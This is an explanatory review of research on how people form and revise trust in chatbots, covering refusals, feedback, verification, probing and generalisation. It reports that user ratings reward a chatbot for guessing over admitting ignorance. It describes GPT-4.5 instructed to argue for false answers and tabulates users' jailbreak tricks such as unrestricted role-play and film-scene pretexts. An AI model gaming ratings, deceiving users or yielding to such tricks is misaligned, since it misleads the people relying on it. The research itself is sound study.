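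Whether a user leaves or stays after a refusal doesn't directly measure trust. Someone may leave because they accept the refusal, or because they have found another chatbot. In one collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of the messages that users wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. The users who wrote those messages seem to have taken the refusal as an obstacle to get past. Both collections attract enthusiasts and people testing the models, so ordinary users may respond differently.

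### What do ratings of a single reply miss?

A rating taken straight after a refusal leaves out what the user expected beforehand and how they feel about it later. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines this longer experience among people who turn to chatbots for mental health support, using a survey of 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, followed by interviews with six users and ten professionals. It divides the experience into five phases: forming expectations, triggering the refusal, reading its wording, receiving a referral to other help, and dealing with the aftermath.

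One user thought of ChatGPT as a possible friend after reading newspaper articles and hearing other people describe their conversations with it. When it refused to discuss something, the user was angry because they thought a friend should talk about anything. Looking back, the user thought ChatGPT "did the right thing" by recommending professional help, a change of view that a satisfaction score taken at the moment of refusal would have missed.

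There are hints of the same pattern in the survey. Participants rated the psychological impact of refusals in written scenarios on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average was 3.49 for the short term and 4.07 for the long term. These ratings were opinions about what would happen, not measured outcomes.

A refusal can also damage trust that has little to do with accuracy. Another user said that alcohol was more tiring with age, and the chatbot, apparently mistaking this personal remark for a medical question, replied that it couldn't give medical advice. The user took the reply as a sign of surveillance, felt that the chatbot was no longer on their side, and began to worry about what would happen to the information they had shared.

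Preferences about wording may also change with experience. One frequent user said that soft refusals, which steer the conversation elsewhere, can feel gentler to newcomers but become "camouflaged" over time because they are hard to recognize. This user preferred hard refusals because they are easy to identify. Zheng and colleagues' experiment found almost the opposite ranking, though each person saw any given style of refusal only once.

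The same user liked that Replika, a companion chatbot, words some of its refusals by saying it is still learning how to talk about a topic. This puts the blame on the system instead of the user, which may spare people some shame. But if the refusal comes from a rule, the wording makes it look like a temporary lack of skill, and the user may keep coming back to see whether the chatbot has learned.

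Tang and colleagues interviewed a few American volunteers and took most of their survey scenarios from online reports that tend to describe bad experiences. Their study therefore shows how differently people can interpret a refusal, but not how common each reaction is.

### Would training on user ratings reward guessing?

If developers trained a chatbot only to satisfy users, ratings like those in Nahar and colleagues' experiment would teach it never to admit ignorance. Take the group that saw two explained refusals, the kind people disliked least. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected satisfaction score is

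3.77p + 2.99(1 − p).

Even a guess that is certain to be wrong (p = 0) scores 2.99, over a point more than the 1.91 for a refusal. The incentive to guess is therefore even stronger than in tests that score errors and "I don't know" equally.

A developer could correct for this by penalizing false answers. With a three-point penalty, answering would score higher than refusing only when the chance of being right was above about 51%. But someone would first have to identify the false answers, and users' ratings alone wouldn't be enough to do that. Professional raters with time to check facts might also score false answers lower than these participants did.

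Developers can reply that user satisfaction is not their only measure. The reward OpenAI used to train GPT-5, for instance, multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score. Zheng and colleagues also found that scores used in training can differ sharply from users' preferences. They tested five public reward models and GPT-4o as a judge. These often scored partial compliance lowest of any refusal style, although users liked it best, and several ranked direct refusals first when the user's motive was malicious.

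This reply is stronger for safety refusals than for admissions of ignorance. A reward model that scores refusals of malicious requests highly may still score a confident false answer above "I don't know", and Zheng and colleagues didn't test that. Adding a check for correct answers doesn't help if a refusal and an error both score zero. Nahar and colleagues recommend that developers separately measure whether the answers are correct, whether the refusals are appropriate, and what users think of both. Developers could then tell whether a rise in satisfaction came from better answers or from more guessing.

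## Do people learn a chatbot's reliability from repeated use?

People can learn how reliable an AI system is if they get ground-truth feedback, meaning that a source other than the system tells them after each answer whether it was right. In experiments without this feedback, people followed advisors that had always been wrong and advisors that had always been right about equally often.

### What can people learn when every answer is marked?

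Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for a system whose stated confidence is misleading. They showed 200 people recruited online 50 one-second animations of coloured dots. After each animation, an AI said which colour had the most dots and gave its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgment was correct. Each correct judgment earned them a cent, and the whole task took about nine minutes.

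The dots were a cover story, with the same number in every colour, so participants could beat chance only by working out how the AI's confidence related to whether it was right. The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each. The typical confidence levels in the table are medians calculated from the study's settings.

| Group | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
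|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People who saw the overconfident AI learned how confident it had to be before its answers were worth trusting. In the first ten trials, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers. In the last ten, they accepted only 19% of its wrong answers but 92% of its right ones, so they had not just become more suspicious of it.

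The reversed pattern was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants failed to get above 60% correct in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Those who failed had mostly stopped using the number but had not learned to interpret it in reverse.

### How does one error change a person's trust?

Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a model of how people translate stated confidence into perceived accuracy. The model uses log-odds, a way of writing a probability p as ln(p / (1 − p)). The log-odds are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is how likely the person thinks the answer is to be right, then

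ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c)).

The intercept b is the person's baseline trust, which raises or lowers v at every confidence level. The slope w is how much weight the person gives to the AI's confidence. A person who takes that confidence at face value has b = 0 and w = 1, and someone who trusts the AI less when it expresses more confidence has a negative w.

After each answer, the person compares what happened with what they expected. The outcome g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, so the surprise is δ = g − v. Both numbers then move in proportion to it:

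b′ = b + α × δ

w′ = w + β × δ × ln(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α and β lie between 0 and 1 and determine how far one surprise moves each number. They can differ from person to person and between right and wrong answers.

Participants started with an average b of about 0.60 and an average w of about 0.69. A stated 90% has log-odds of 2.197, so the perceived log-odds are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.197 = 2.116, which is a probability of about 89%. Suppose the answer is then wrong, which makes δ about −0.893, and that both learning rates are 0.18, a value chosen for illustration:

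b′ = 0.60 − 0.18 × 0.893 = 0.439

w′ = 0.69 − 0.18 × 0.893 × 2.197 = 0.337

The next time the AI states 90%, the perceived log-odds are 0.439 + 0.337 × 2.197 = 1.179, or about 76%. One confident mistake has lowered the perceived probability by 13 percentage points. If the answer had been right, the person would have read the next 90% as about 90%, a gain of only one point, because they already expected a high-confidence answer to be right.

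In this example, the mistake also makes the person take low confidence less seriously. The slope is now flatter, so they read a stated 10% as about a 43% chance of being right, up from about 29%. The participants who saw the overconfident AI largely avoided this side effect. According to the fitted model, the AI's errors mainly lowered their baseline trust (a learning rate of 0.46, against 0.05 for the slope), while its correct answers led them to give its stated confidence more weight. They began by reading a stated 50% as a 65% chance of being right and ended by reading it as roughly 13%.

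The model matched 75% of participants' individual judgments, compared with 50% for guessing. It summarizes how their choices changed well, but it doesn't show that anyone was doing this arithmetic in their head.

### What do people learn without feedback?

Li and Steyvers gave feedback to everyone, so their experiment can't show whether people need it. Jones, Wong and colleagues varied the feedback across four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, one at a time, and answered each again.

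In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. The first four conversations gave it a track record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. The table leaves out a group in the first two experiments whose advisor was right half the time, and people in the third who saw only a one-line hint.

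| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Average confidence in original fifth answer | Switched, advisor always right before | Switched, advisor always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 21% | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 23% | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 95% | 67% | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 95% | 38% | 48% |

(The student numbers for the first two experiments include the omitted group.)

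Without feedback, the advisor's record made no reliable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, so it doesn't mean that being wrong made the advisor more persuasive. The third experiment is the strongest evidence that feedback matters, because the researchers randomly assigned people to get feedback or not.

Feedback didn't fully protect people who were unsure of their own answer. In the first experiment, participants had just seen the advisor fail four times in a row, and 61% still let it change their mind. They rated it as unreliable (2.5 on a seven-point scale), so their reliance on it hadn't fallen as far as their stated trust.

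A good record can also lead people to accept a wrong answer. In the third experiment, the advisor's fifth answer was always false, and it contradicted a correct answer that participants had been almost certain of. Two-thirds of those who had seen the advisor answer correctly four times gave up their correct answer. They had learned accurately how often the advisor was right, but that isn't enough to tell which answer will be wrong.

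Jones and colleagues found little sign that people start out wary and grow more trusting as a chatbot gives correct answers. In their fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, 83% of people switched answers the first time the AI disagreed with them. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, which was not a reliable increase. Because trust started near its maximum, feedback mostly lowered it.

### Why doesn't catching an error lower trust?

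Participants without feedback resisted some false arguments. In the second experiment, when the AI disagreed with them on the first question, 88% switched if it was arguing for the truth and 54% if it was arguing for a falsehood. But hearing false arguments didn't make them warier of the AI. By the fifth conversation, people who had heard four false arguments were as easy to persuade as people who had heard four true ones.

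Jones and colleagues suggest that participants may have been confident enough to keep their answers but not to conclude that the AI advisor was unreliable. That caution was reasonable, because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. If they had judged the AI by their own confident answers, they would have counted many of its correct answers as mistakes.

Confidence still protected people somewhat, mainly when they were right. Across the experiments, the researchers estimated that an AI would persuade 82% of people who were right but only 50% confident, and 60% of those who were right and 90% confident. For people who started out wrong, the same rise in confidence lowered the figure only from 83% to 77%. Knowing the subject therefore helps, but people often turn to a chatbot because they lack that knowledge.

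The design also removed the rate of agreement as a clue to an advisor's reliability, which people might use in everyday life. Of the first four questions, the participant had confidently answered two correctly and two incorrectly. An advisor that was always right agreed with the two correct answers and disagreed with the other two, while one that was always wrong did the reverse, so both agreed twice and disagreed twice. Outside the laboratory, a nurse who is usually right about drug doses would find that a bad chatbot disagreed with her more often than a good one did, and might learn from that without being told the correct doses.

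Some earlier research suggests that people can learn an advisor's reliability without feedback when the clues are better. Jones and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people judged advisors who estimated the dates of historical events. An estimate centuries away from any plausible date is a clear sign that the advisor doesn't know the answer. A wrong choice between two options is much harder to recognize as ignorance, especially when it comes with a fluent argument.

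### Do people trust human advisors in the same way?

In the fourth experiment, 263 people recruited online discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and all received feedback. Across all five conversations, they ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time.

A better record made people more likely to switch to an AI advisor, but not reliably more likely to switch to a human one. In the last conversation, 90% of people switched to an AI that had been right four times, compared with 55% for one that had been right twice. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%. The researchers hadn't told participants which kind of advisor they had, but 94% of those who talked to the AI recognized it as one.

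The human advisors were ordinary participants who had to defend an assigned answer, often on a subject they knew little about, so this doesn't show that people trust chatbots more than experts. Even when the assigned answer was right, these advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations, against about 5% for the AI. One claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Listeners may have discounted an advisor's good record when the explanations were poor, and a doctor or an engineer would presumably explain a right answer better.

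### How often do ordinary users get feedback?

The two sets of results are consistent given how much feedback participants received. Li and Steyvers gave each participant 50 verdicts on the AI, while Jones and colleagues gave some participants four before the final test and the others none. People learned a good deal from 50 verdicts, something from four, and nothing measurable without any. The dot experiment's task was also simpler, because participants had no opinion of their own to defend and no argument to resist.

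How much feedback people get in ordinary use is unknown. Jones and colleagues argue that it is rare, though they did not measure it. People tend to ask about things they don't know, which makes mistakes hard for them to spot. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A job application may be rejected for reasons unrelated to the cover letter the chatbot wrote. Some historical or personal questions never get a settled answer.

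The amount of feedback must also vary with the task. A program that crashes or a broken link reveals an error within seconds, but users may never notice a mistake in a summary of a long report. Someone who uses the same chatbot for coding and summarizing could develop well-founded trust in its code but have almost no basis for trusting its summaries.

Partial feedback can be misleading as well as scarce. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and the user discovers only five of the errors. If the user assumes the other 95 answers were right, the chatbot will seem 95% accurate when it is 80% accurate. More use won't correct this impression as long as the same kinds of error stay hidden. The user would have to check answers that looked fine.

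### Do people check answers for themselves?

Many people could get their own feedback on a chatbot by looking up its answers, and some do so constantly. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could open a Google search with a button next to the chatbot or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Eighty-two people visited at least one non-AI page for every question, and 63 never visited one.

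In a study by Yazan and colleagues, whether people checked a chatbot's answer elsewhere depended far more on the person than on the answer. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. How often they checked also didn't change over the six questions, so there was no sign that they were learning when to check. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check. The researchers treat this as the effect of prior trust, but they measured trust after the task, so the task may have influenced it.

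People still relied on the chatbot when they could search the web. They were far more accurate when it was right than when it was wrong, and those who visited more web pages were not reliably more accurate. People who tended to consult other AI tools did better overall, but a given person did no better on the questions where they used those tools more. The advantage may therefore come from differences between people rather than from the tools.

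Searching helped so little partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict, such as the year in which a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. They counted 2009, for France, as correct. They counted the chatbot's answer, 2000, for Estonia, as wrong, but concede that it could be right under a looser reading. Searching would probably help more with an ordinary question.

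People who used chatbots more often tended to trust them more, with a modest correlation of 0.33. They also knew more about terms such as "hallucination" and "token", and people with this knowledge were better at rejecting wrong answers. Use may build both trust and knowledge, or people who already have them may use chatbots more.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German campus three times in about six months. The results hint at what happens as use grows. The share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%, and the average rating of its reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 on an eight-point scale. The share who felt able to check solutions to difficult problems rose from 86% to 91%, then fell to 68%.

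The drop could mean that people were losing the ability to check, or that they had become more realistic about an ability they never had. Hümmer and colleagues asked only how people felt and did not test their checking skills. The three rounds had 21, 36 and 23 participants, who were not all the same people, so a few answers could account for much of the change. The study also had no comparison group that didn't use AI.

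By the last round, 70% of participants used AI to check whether something was correct, up from 52% in the first. A chatbot can catch mistakes this way, but its checks of its own answers can also be wrong. A user who relies on the chatbot for both the answer and the check may see agreement every time and learn nothing about how often it is wrong.

### Why do some people's beliefs stay the same?

People often report the same belief about an AI's reliability as before, even when they get feedback on every answer. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, with ten trials per task. In each trial, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they thought the AI was to be right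 in future. They gave the same rating as before in 67.3% of the 7,200 trials.

The researchers compared the changes with a standard rule for learning from successes and failures. The rule treats a person's starting belief p₀ as if it rested on S earlier answers. After c right answers and f wrong ones, the belief should be

(S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f).

Someone who starts at 90% with S = 10 should move to 10/11, or 90.9%, after a right answer and to 9/11, or 81.8%, after a wrong one. A person who thinks in round numbers would reasonably report 90% again after the right answer, so an unchanged number is weak evidence that someone has learned nothing.

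On average, people's reported beliefs changed about half as much as the rule prescribes. Most reports did not change at all, while those that did changed by nearly the full amount. The second figure overstates how closely people followed the rule, because it excludes every occasion when a person should have changed their report and didn't. Reports were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person expected, as in Li and Steyvers's model, where a bigger surprise has a bigger effect.

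But rounding can't be the whole explanation. Some participants never changed their number within any task, even though the feedback they received was just as surprising as everyone else's. Their beliefs were off by an average of about 30 percentage points at both the start and end of a task. Among people who changed their number at least once, the average error fell from about 31 points to 21.

Biswas and colleagues found that knowledge about AI, enjoyment of hard thinking and a general tendency to trust machines did not predict who would report the same belief throughout a task. Some people did so in one task but not in the others, which suggests that failing to update isn't a fixed trait.

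### How far do these experiments apply to everyday use?

The dot experiment probably makes learning look easier than it is with a real chatbot. In the standard group, the AI almost always stated higher confidence when it was right than when it was wrong, and its confidence would have an AUROC above 0.99 before rounding. The reversed group saw the opposite pattern. Sánchez tested six flagship models on financial documents and estimated AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.85. Someone using the lowest-scoring model could practise for months and still learn little from its percentages, because they barely distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

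Participants also did only one task, with an AI whose behaviour never changed. A real chatbot's stated confidence can mean different things on different tasks, so a user would have to learn how to interpret it for each kind of work. A more accurate chatbot also gives users fewer mistakes to learn from. The AI in the dot experiment made about 25 errors in 50 answers, but one that is right 90% of the time would take about 250 answers to make as many, and the user would need to know whether each one was right.

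The puzzle experiments may exaggerate reliance in some ways. Jones and colleagues told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, whereas most chatbot errors are unintended. Participants earned nothing for a right answer and could not look anything up. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine has more reason to be careful and can ask a pharmacist.

In other ways, the puzzles made a bad advisor unusually easy to detect, because it was wrong every time and people who received feedback found out within minutes. Unreliability is much harder to notice in a real chatbot that is wrong one time in ten on some topic and often gives good answers on others. But real users have hundreds of conversations in which to notice a pattern, and none of these experiments lasted longer than a single session.

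## What happens when users set out to find a chatbot's limits?

People who look for a chatbot's faults often don't find the ones they expect, and they tend to trust the chatbot more afterwards. The answers they see also change how well they expect it to do on tasks they haven't tried. These expectations can be badly wrong, because a chatbot's strengths and weaknesses don't follow the same pattern as a person's.

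### Does looking for faults lower trust?

In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Participants used a tool to talk to the chatbot and flag issues, and they could raise whatever they liked. They held 551 conversations and mainly looked into matters related to their everyday use.

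Participants often failed to find the problems they expected. Overall, they considered the chatbot more trustworthy after the task than before, whether or not they had found a problem. Trust could rise quickly even among people who started out sceptical. Those who trusted the chatbot more at the start were less likely to flag a problem.

This last result resembles Yazan and colleagues' finding that trusting users checked less, but Tolsdorf and colleagues measured trust before the task, so the task can't have influenced it. Trusting participants may have searched less thoroughly or judged the same replies more leniently.

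Trustworthiness can mean more than accuracy in this kind of research. *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey of 123 American users, measured trust with 11 statements about a chatbot's competence, reliability, integrity and benevolence. If people judge a chatbot this broadly, two pleasant and useful conversations can raise their opinion of it without showing how often it is wrong. The most frequent users in the survey reported the highest trust, as in Yazan and colleagues' study, and saw the least risk.

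### What do people try?

Participants in the 2026 study often looked for obvious problems, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts, according to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*. Tolsdorf says in it that ordinary users seem to lack a systematic way to probe a model, and that this probably matters most for subtle harms such as implicit bias.

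People also test chatbots without any researcher asking them to. Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng (2025), in *Interrogating AI*, analysed 372 randomly chosen posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, all from before 10 January 2023. More than half (201) described playing with the chatbot. In many of these, users asked for nonsense stories or impressions of famous people, but in 37 they challenged its abilities and in 27 they tried to trick it, mostly to get round its restrictions.

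| What users tried | Posts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language and maths puzzles | 18 | Asking whether 27 is a prime number (ChatGPT said it was) |
| Pushing until it reached a limit | 12 | Asking for shorter and shorter descriptions of the United States |
| Exposing contradictions | 7 | Asking for the least populated capital, then about Vatican City |
| Asking it to drop its rules | 14 | Telling it to play a character with no restrictions |
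| Changing the stated purpose | 10 | Saying that forbidden instructions were for a film scene |
| Disguising the language | 3 | Writing the request in a computer encoding |

The puzzles work as tests because the user already knows the answer. The question about capitals can reveal an error even to a user who doesn't. ChatGPT named Nauru as the least populated capital, then correctly gave the much smaller population of Vatican City and agreed that it was a capital. A contradiction like this proves that at least one answer is wrong, whereas consistent answers are much weaker evidence that the chatbot is right.

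Tricks can also show users that a chatbot refused because of a rule, not a lack of ability. If it refuses a request and then fulfils it once the user mentions a film, it had the ability all along.

Neither method works well for finding bias. Suppose a chatbot writes slightly less enthusiastic job references for women than for men. Each letter may look fair on its own, so a user who reads only one will find nothing. To detect the bias, the user would have to request many pairs of letters, changing only the name within each pair, and compare them. In 12 of the Reddit posts, users did probe for bias or ethical failings, but they typically tried to force the chatbot into making an objectionable statement. One user pressed it to name the most logical religion until it gave an answer.

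The posts can't show how often ChatGPT failed these tests, because people are more likely to share a funny mistake than a correct answer. They also describe a model that is now nearly four years old. Favourite puzzles become less useful as tests once their answers spread online, because a newer model may have learned them in training, and a user may then be testing little more than its memory.

### Why would trust rise even after someone finds a problem?

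Many participants treated a session of trick questions as what the University of Maryland calls a personal audit, and assumed the chatbot was reliable if it passed. A pass justifies a little more trust. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot is biased, and their questions have a 20% chance of exposing any bias. If they find none, their estimate should fall only to about 44%. If the questions had a 90% chance of exposing it, the estimate should fall to about 9%. Users who overestimate how likely their questions are to expose bias will therefore gain too much confidence from a pass.

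That explanation doesn't cover the people who found a problem and still trusted the chatbot more afterward. Some of them may have expected worse. A person who feared open racism and found a mild political slant could reasonably think better of the chatbot.

Tolsdorf and colleagues point to surface cues, especially how well the chatbot performs and how useful it seems. These cues would affect all users, whatever they found. Gulati and Oliver (2026) call the general tendency a halo effect, in which people notice one good trait, such as fluency or politeness, and assume the chatbot is also competent and accurate.

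Citations are a well-tested example of such a cue. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports an experiment in which a live chatbot gave participants answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations increased trust more than random ones. Participants who hovered over the citations to check them tended to trust the answers less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

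Knowing that chatbots make mistakes doesn't necessarily protect people from these cues. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) studied a chatbot that helps voters compare political parties. Most interviewees already knew something about chatbots' limitations, but few questioned what this one told them, and none could recall a specific falsehood. One interviewee, who disliked AI and had never used a chatbot before, trusted it because it appeared competent.

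The third explanation from Tolsdorf and colleagues is that people take a reply as deliberate and reasoned, when the program produced it partly by chance. Voters learn something about a politician's views from a fair answer about immigration, but a chatbot's fair answer may be one of several it could have given to the same question, and the next user may get a worse one. A participant who thinks the reply is the chatbot's considered position has no reason to ask again.

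People may also warm to a chatbot whenever they use one, in which case probing may have made no difference. In the In-Mind article *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, researchers describe their experiment on numerical estimates. Participants gave ChatGPT's advice more weight when it came with an explanation or when they could ask for one, even though they were not looking for faults. Ratings from before and after a probing task can't separate the effect of probing from the effect of the conversation. That would take a second group who used the same chatbot for ordinary tasks.

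A rise in trust also doesn't show that people ended up trusting the chatbot too much, since they may have started out trusting it too little. In the survey *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), only 11% of respondents found the results of generative AI very trustworthy. Whether the probing improved people's calibration depends on how often this chatbot gives unfair or false replies in everyday use. But trust rose regardless of what people found, which seems like a mistake, because if the search had worked as a test, its result should have affected their trust.

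### How do people extend one answer to other tasks?

Nobody can test a chatbot on every task they might give it, so people generalize from the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the pattern behind these guesses the human generalization function. The function takes one question and the model's answer to it, and returns a person's belief that the model will answer another question correctly.

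The researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly. Each person then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey did not name the model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests for language models and covered subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles. The researchers collected 18,972 of these paired estimates.

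When the researchers paired questions at random in a pilot, seeing an answer to the first question usually didn't change people's estimate for the second. The main survey therefore concentrated on pairs that an algorithm predicted would change people's minds. BERT, a small language model, then learned to predict from the text when a belief would change. It had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a prediction based only on whether the first answer was right. This suggests that people's generalizations follow a fairly regular pattern, which depends in large part on the subject of the questions.

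Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. For random pairs, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that a person would change their belief after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Both figures may be too high, because BERT was trained on pairs chosen to change people's minds. It predicted that a right answer to a simple question about colours would do little for people's expectations in advanced chemistry, while a wrong answer would affect them more. It also predicted that a right answer about a television sitcom would hardly affect expectations about arithmetic.

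An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people generalize more broadly, expecting an AI's abilities to rise and fall together even after seeing evidence that they didn't. The two results are compatible if people start with a general idea of how good an AI is and revise it only when a new answer seems relevant. People with such an idea may not notice when a chatbot is excellent at one task and poor at another.

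### How can a more capable model do worse?

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who tries both correctly decides to use the first only for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the second can do all three kinds of maths.

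Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind, a right answer is worth one point and a wrong one costs λ points. The first model earns 100 points on the questions it receives. The second gets 200 right and 100 wrong, which earns

200 − 100λ.

The second model does worse once the penalty for a mistake exceeds one point. At ten points per mistake, it scores −800. It can answer everything the first model can and more, but its user gave it 100 questions it can't answer. The harm comes from an unpredictable gap in its abilities, and a user who knew about the gap would be better off with the second model at any penalty.

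The researchers then looked for this effect in eight real models, including GPT-4 and Alpaca, a much smaller one. They did not have people hand over any work. They used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer, and compared that belief with how the model did on the second question. If b is the belief, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each comparison scores

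y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b).

This rewards high trust in right answers and low trust in wrong ones, with α as the weight on wrong answers. A given α represents a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α). The researchers rescaled the average so that perfect beliefs score 1.

With equal weights, GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) and Alpaca the worst (0.466). When the weights were set for a user who insists on 99% confidence, the order reversed, and Alpaca scored 0.392 to GPT-4's 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give users false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

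The imaginary example is more convincing than this measurement. The gap of 0.013 is tiny and comes from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. The rescaling also removes most of the benefit of making fewer mistakes. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people trust the answers that turn out to be wrong, and that trust is a little over 60% for both models. If one model got 20 questions in 100 wrong and another got 60 wrong, people would mistakenly trust about 12 answers from the first and 36 from the second, yet the two models would score about the same. The result does suggest that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than Alpaca's, so users can't count on a stronger model to have more predictable weak points.

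### Do people expect AI to find hard what people find hard?

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) attribute some of these wrong guesses to what they call human projection. People assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for an AI, and judge its successes and failures accordingly.

When judging people, a mistake on an easy problem is much stronger evidence of weak ability than a mistake on a hard one. Suppose strong maths students fail an easy problem 1% of the time and weak students fail it 20% of the time. If there are equally many of each, a failure is 20 times as likely to come from a weak student. On a hard problem, the failure rates might be 40% and 80%, so a failure is only twice as likely to come from a weak student. The same reasoning fails for an AI whose mistakes don't follow the human order of difficulty.

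Dreyfuss and Raux tested the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people recruited online, but the share of people who failed a problem did not help predict whether ChatGPT would fail it.

Other participants earned money for predicting how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do. A problem's difficulty for humans should have had almost no influence on predictions for ChatGPT, but it influenced them about half as strongly as it influenced predictions for a person. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed a problem that people find easy, and gained more after it solved one that people find hard.

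In another experiment, sixty rounds of practice didn't fully correct this. The 117 participants repeatedly chose whether to give a maths problem to a human or an AI, and learned whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. At the end, participants chose who would do ten problems of each type.

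When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants gave it every problem and 55% chose the best policy. When the researchers presented the same AI as a neutral "black box", only 15% gave it every problem and 73% chose the best policy. A humanlike design seems to encourage people to expect humanlike strengths. The mistake had a small effect on the score, since giving the AI every problem would solve 13.2 of the 20 on average, compared with 14.4 for the best policy. Participants also saw only the results of the option they picked, so anyone who always picked the AI never found out that humans did better on the easy problems.

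People also react more strongly to mistakes that no human would make. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while an answer about brands of baby food is equally useless but much stranger. Strange mistakes reduced trust by 75% more than understandable ones. Of the parents who saw strange mistakes, 39% later asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable ones. Parents had rated most of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so an odd mistake was a poor reason to stop using it.

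These parents lost trust after seeing mistakes, while the people in Tolsdorf and colleagues' study gained trust even when they found a problem. The parents saw only failures the researchers had chosen. People who probe a chatbot themselves see the problems they find alongside many competent replies, and even a reply they flag as unfair may still make the system look capable.

### Does solving an integral show that a chatbot can count?

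Suppose a user watches a chatbot solve a hard integral, then pastes in a guest list of about 140 names and asks how many there are. Expecting a correct count would be reasonable if a person had solved the integral, since people learn to count long before they learn calculus. Chatbots don't acquire skills in that order. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed a business school course but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry".

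Seeing a chatbot solve the integral should raise the user's trust in its counting only to the extent that reliable counters solve it more often than unreliable ones. Suppose the user starts with even odds that this chatbot counts reliably. If 90% of reliable counters and 75% of unreliable ones could solve the integral, seeing it solved raises the chance from 50% to only about 55%. If only 5% of unreliable counters could solve it, as might be true of people, the chance would rise to about 95%. A user who trusts the count because the chatbot solved the integral is in effect judging the chatbot as if it were a person.

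The user should also check the integral by differentiating the answer to see whether it gives back the original expression. Solving a famous textbook integral is weaker evidence than solving a new one, because the model may have memorized the solution.

Solving an integral is better evidence that a chatbot can count a list of names if it uses the same method for both. If it writes and runs a program each time, its success with the integral at least shows that the tool works. The user would still have to confirm that the whole list reached the program. If the chatbot leaves out three names when copying the list, the program will count the rest correctly and give the wrong total.

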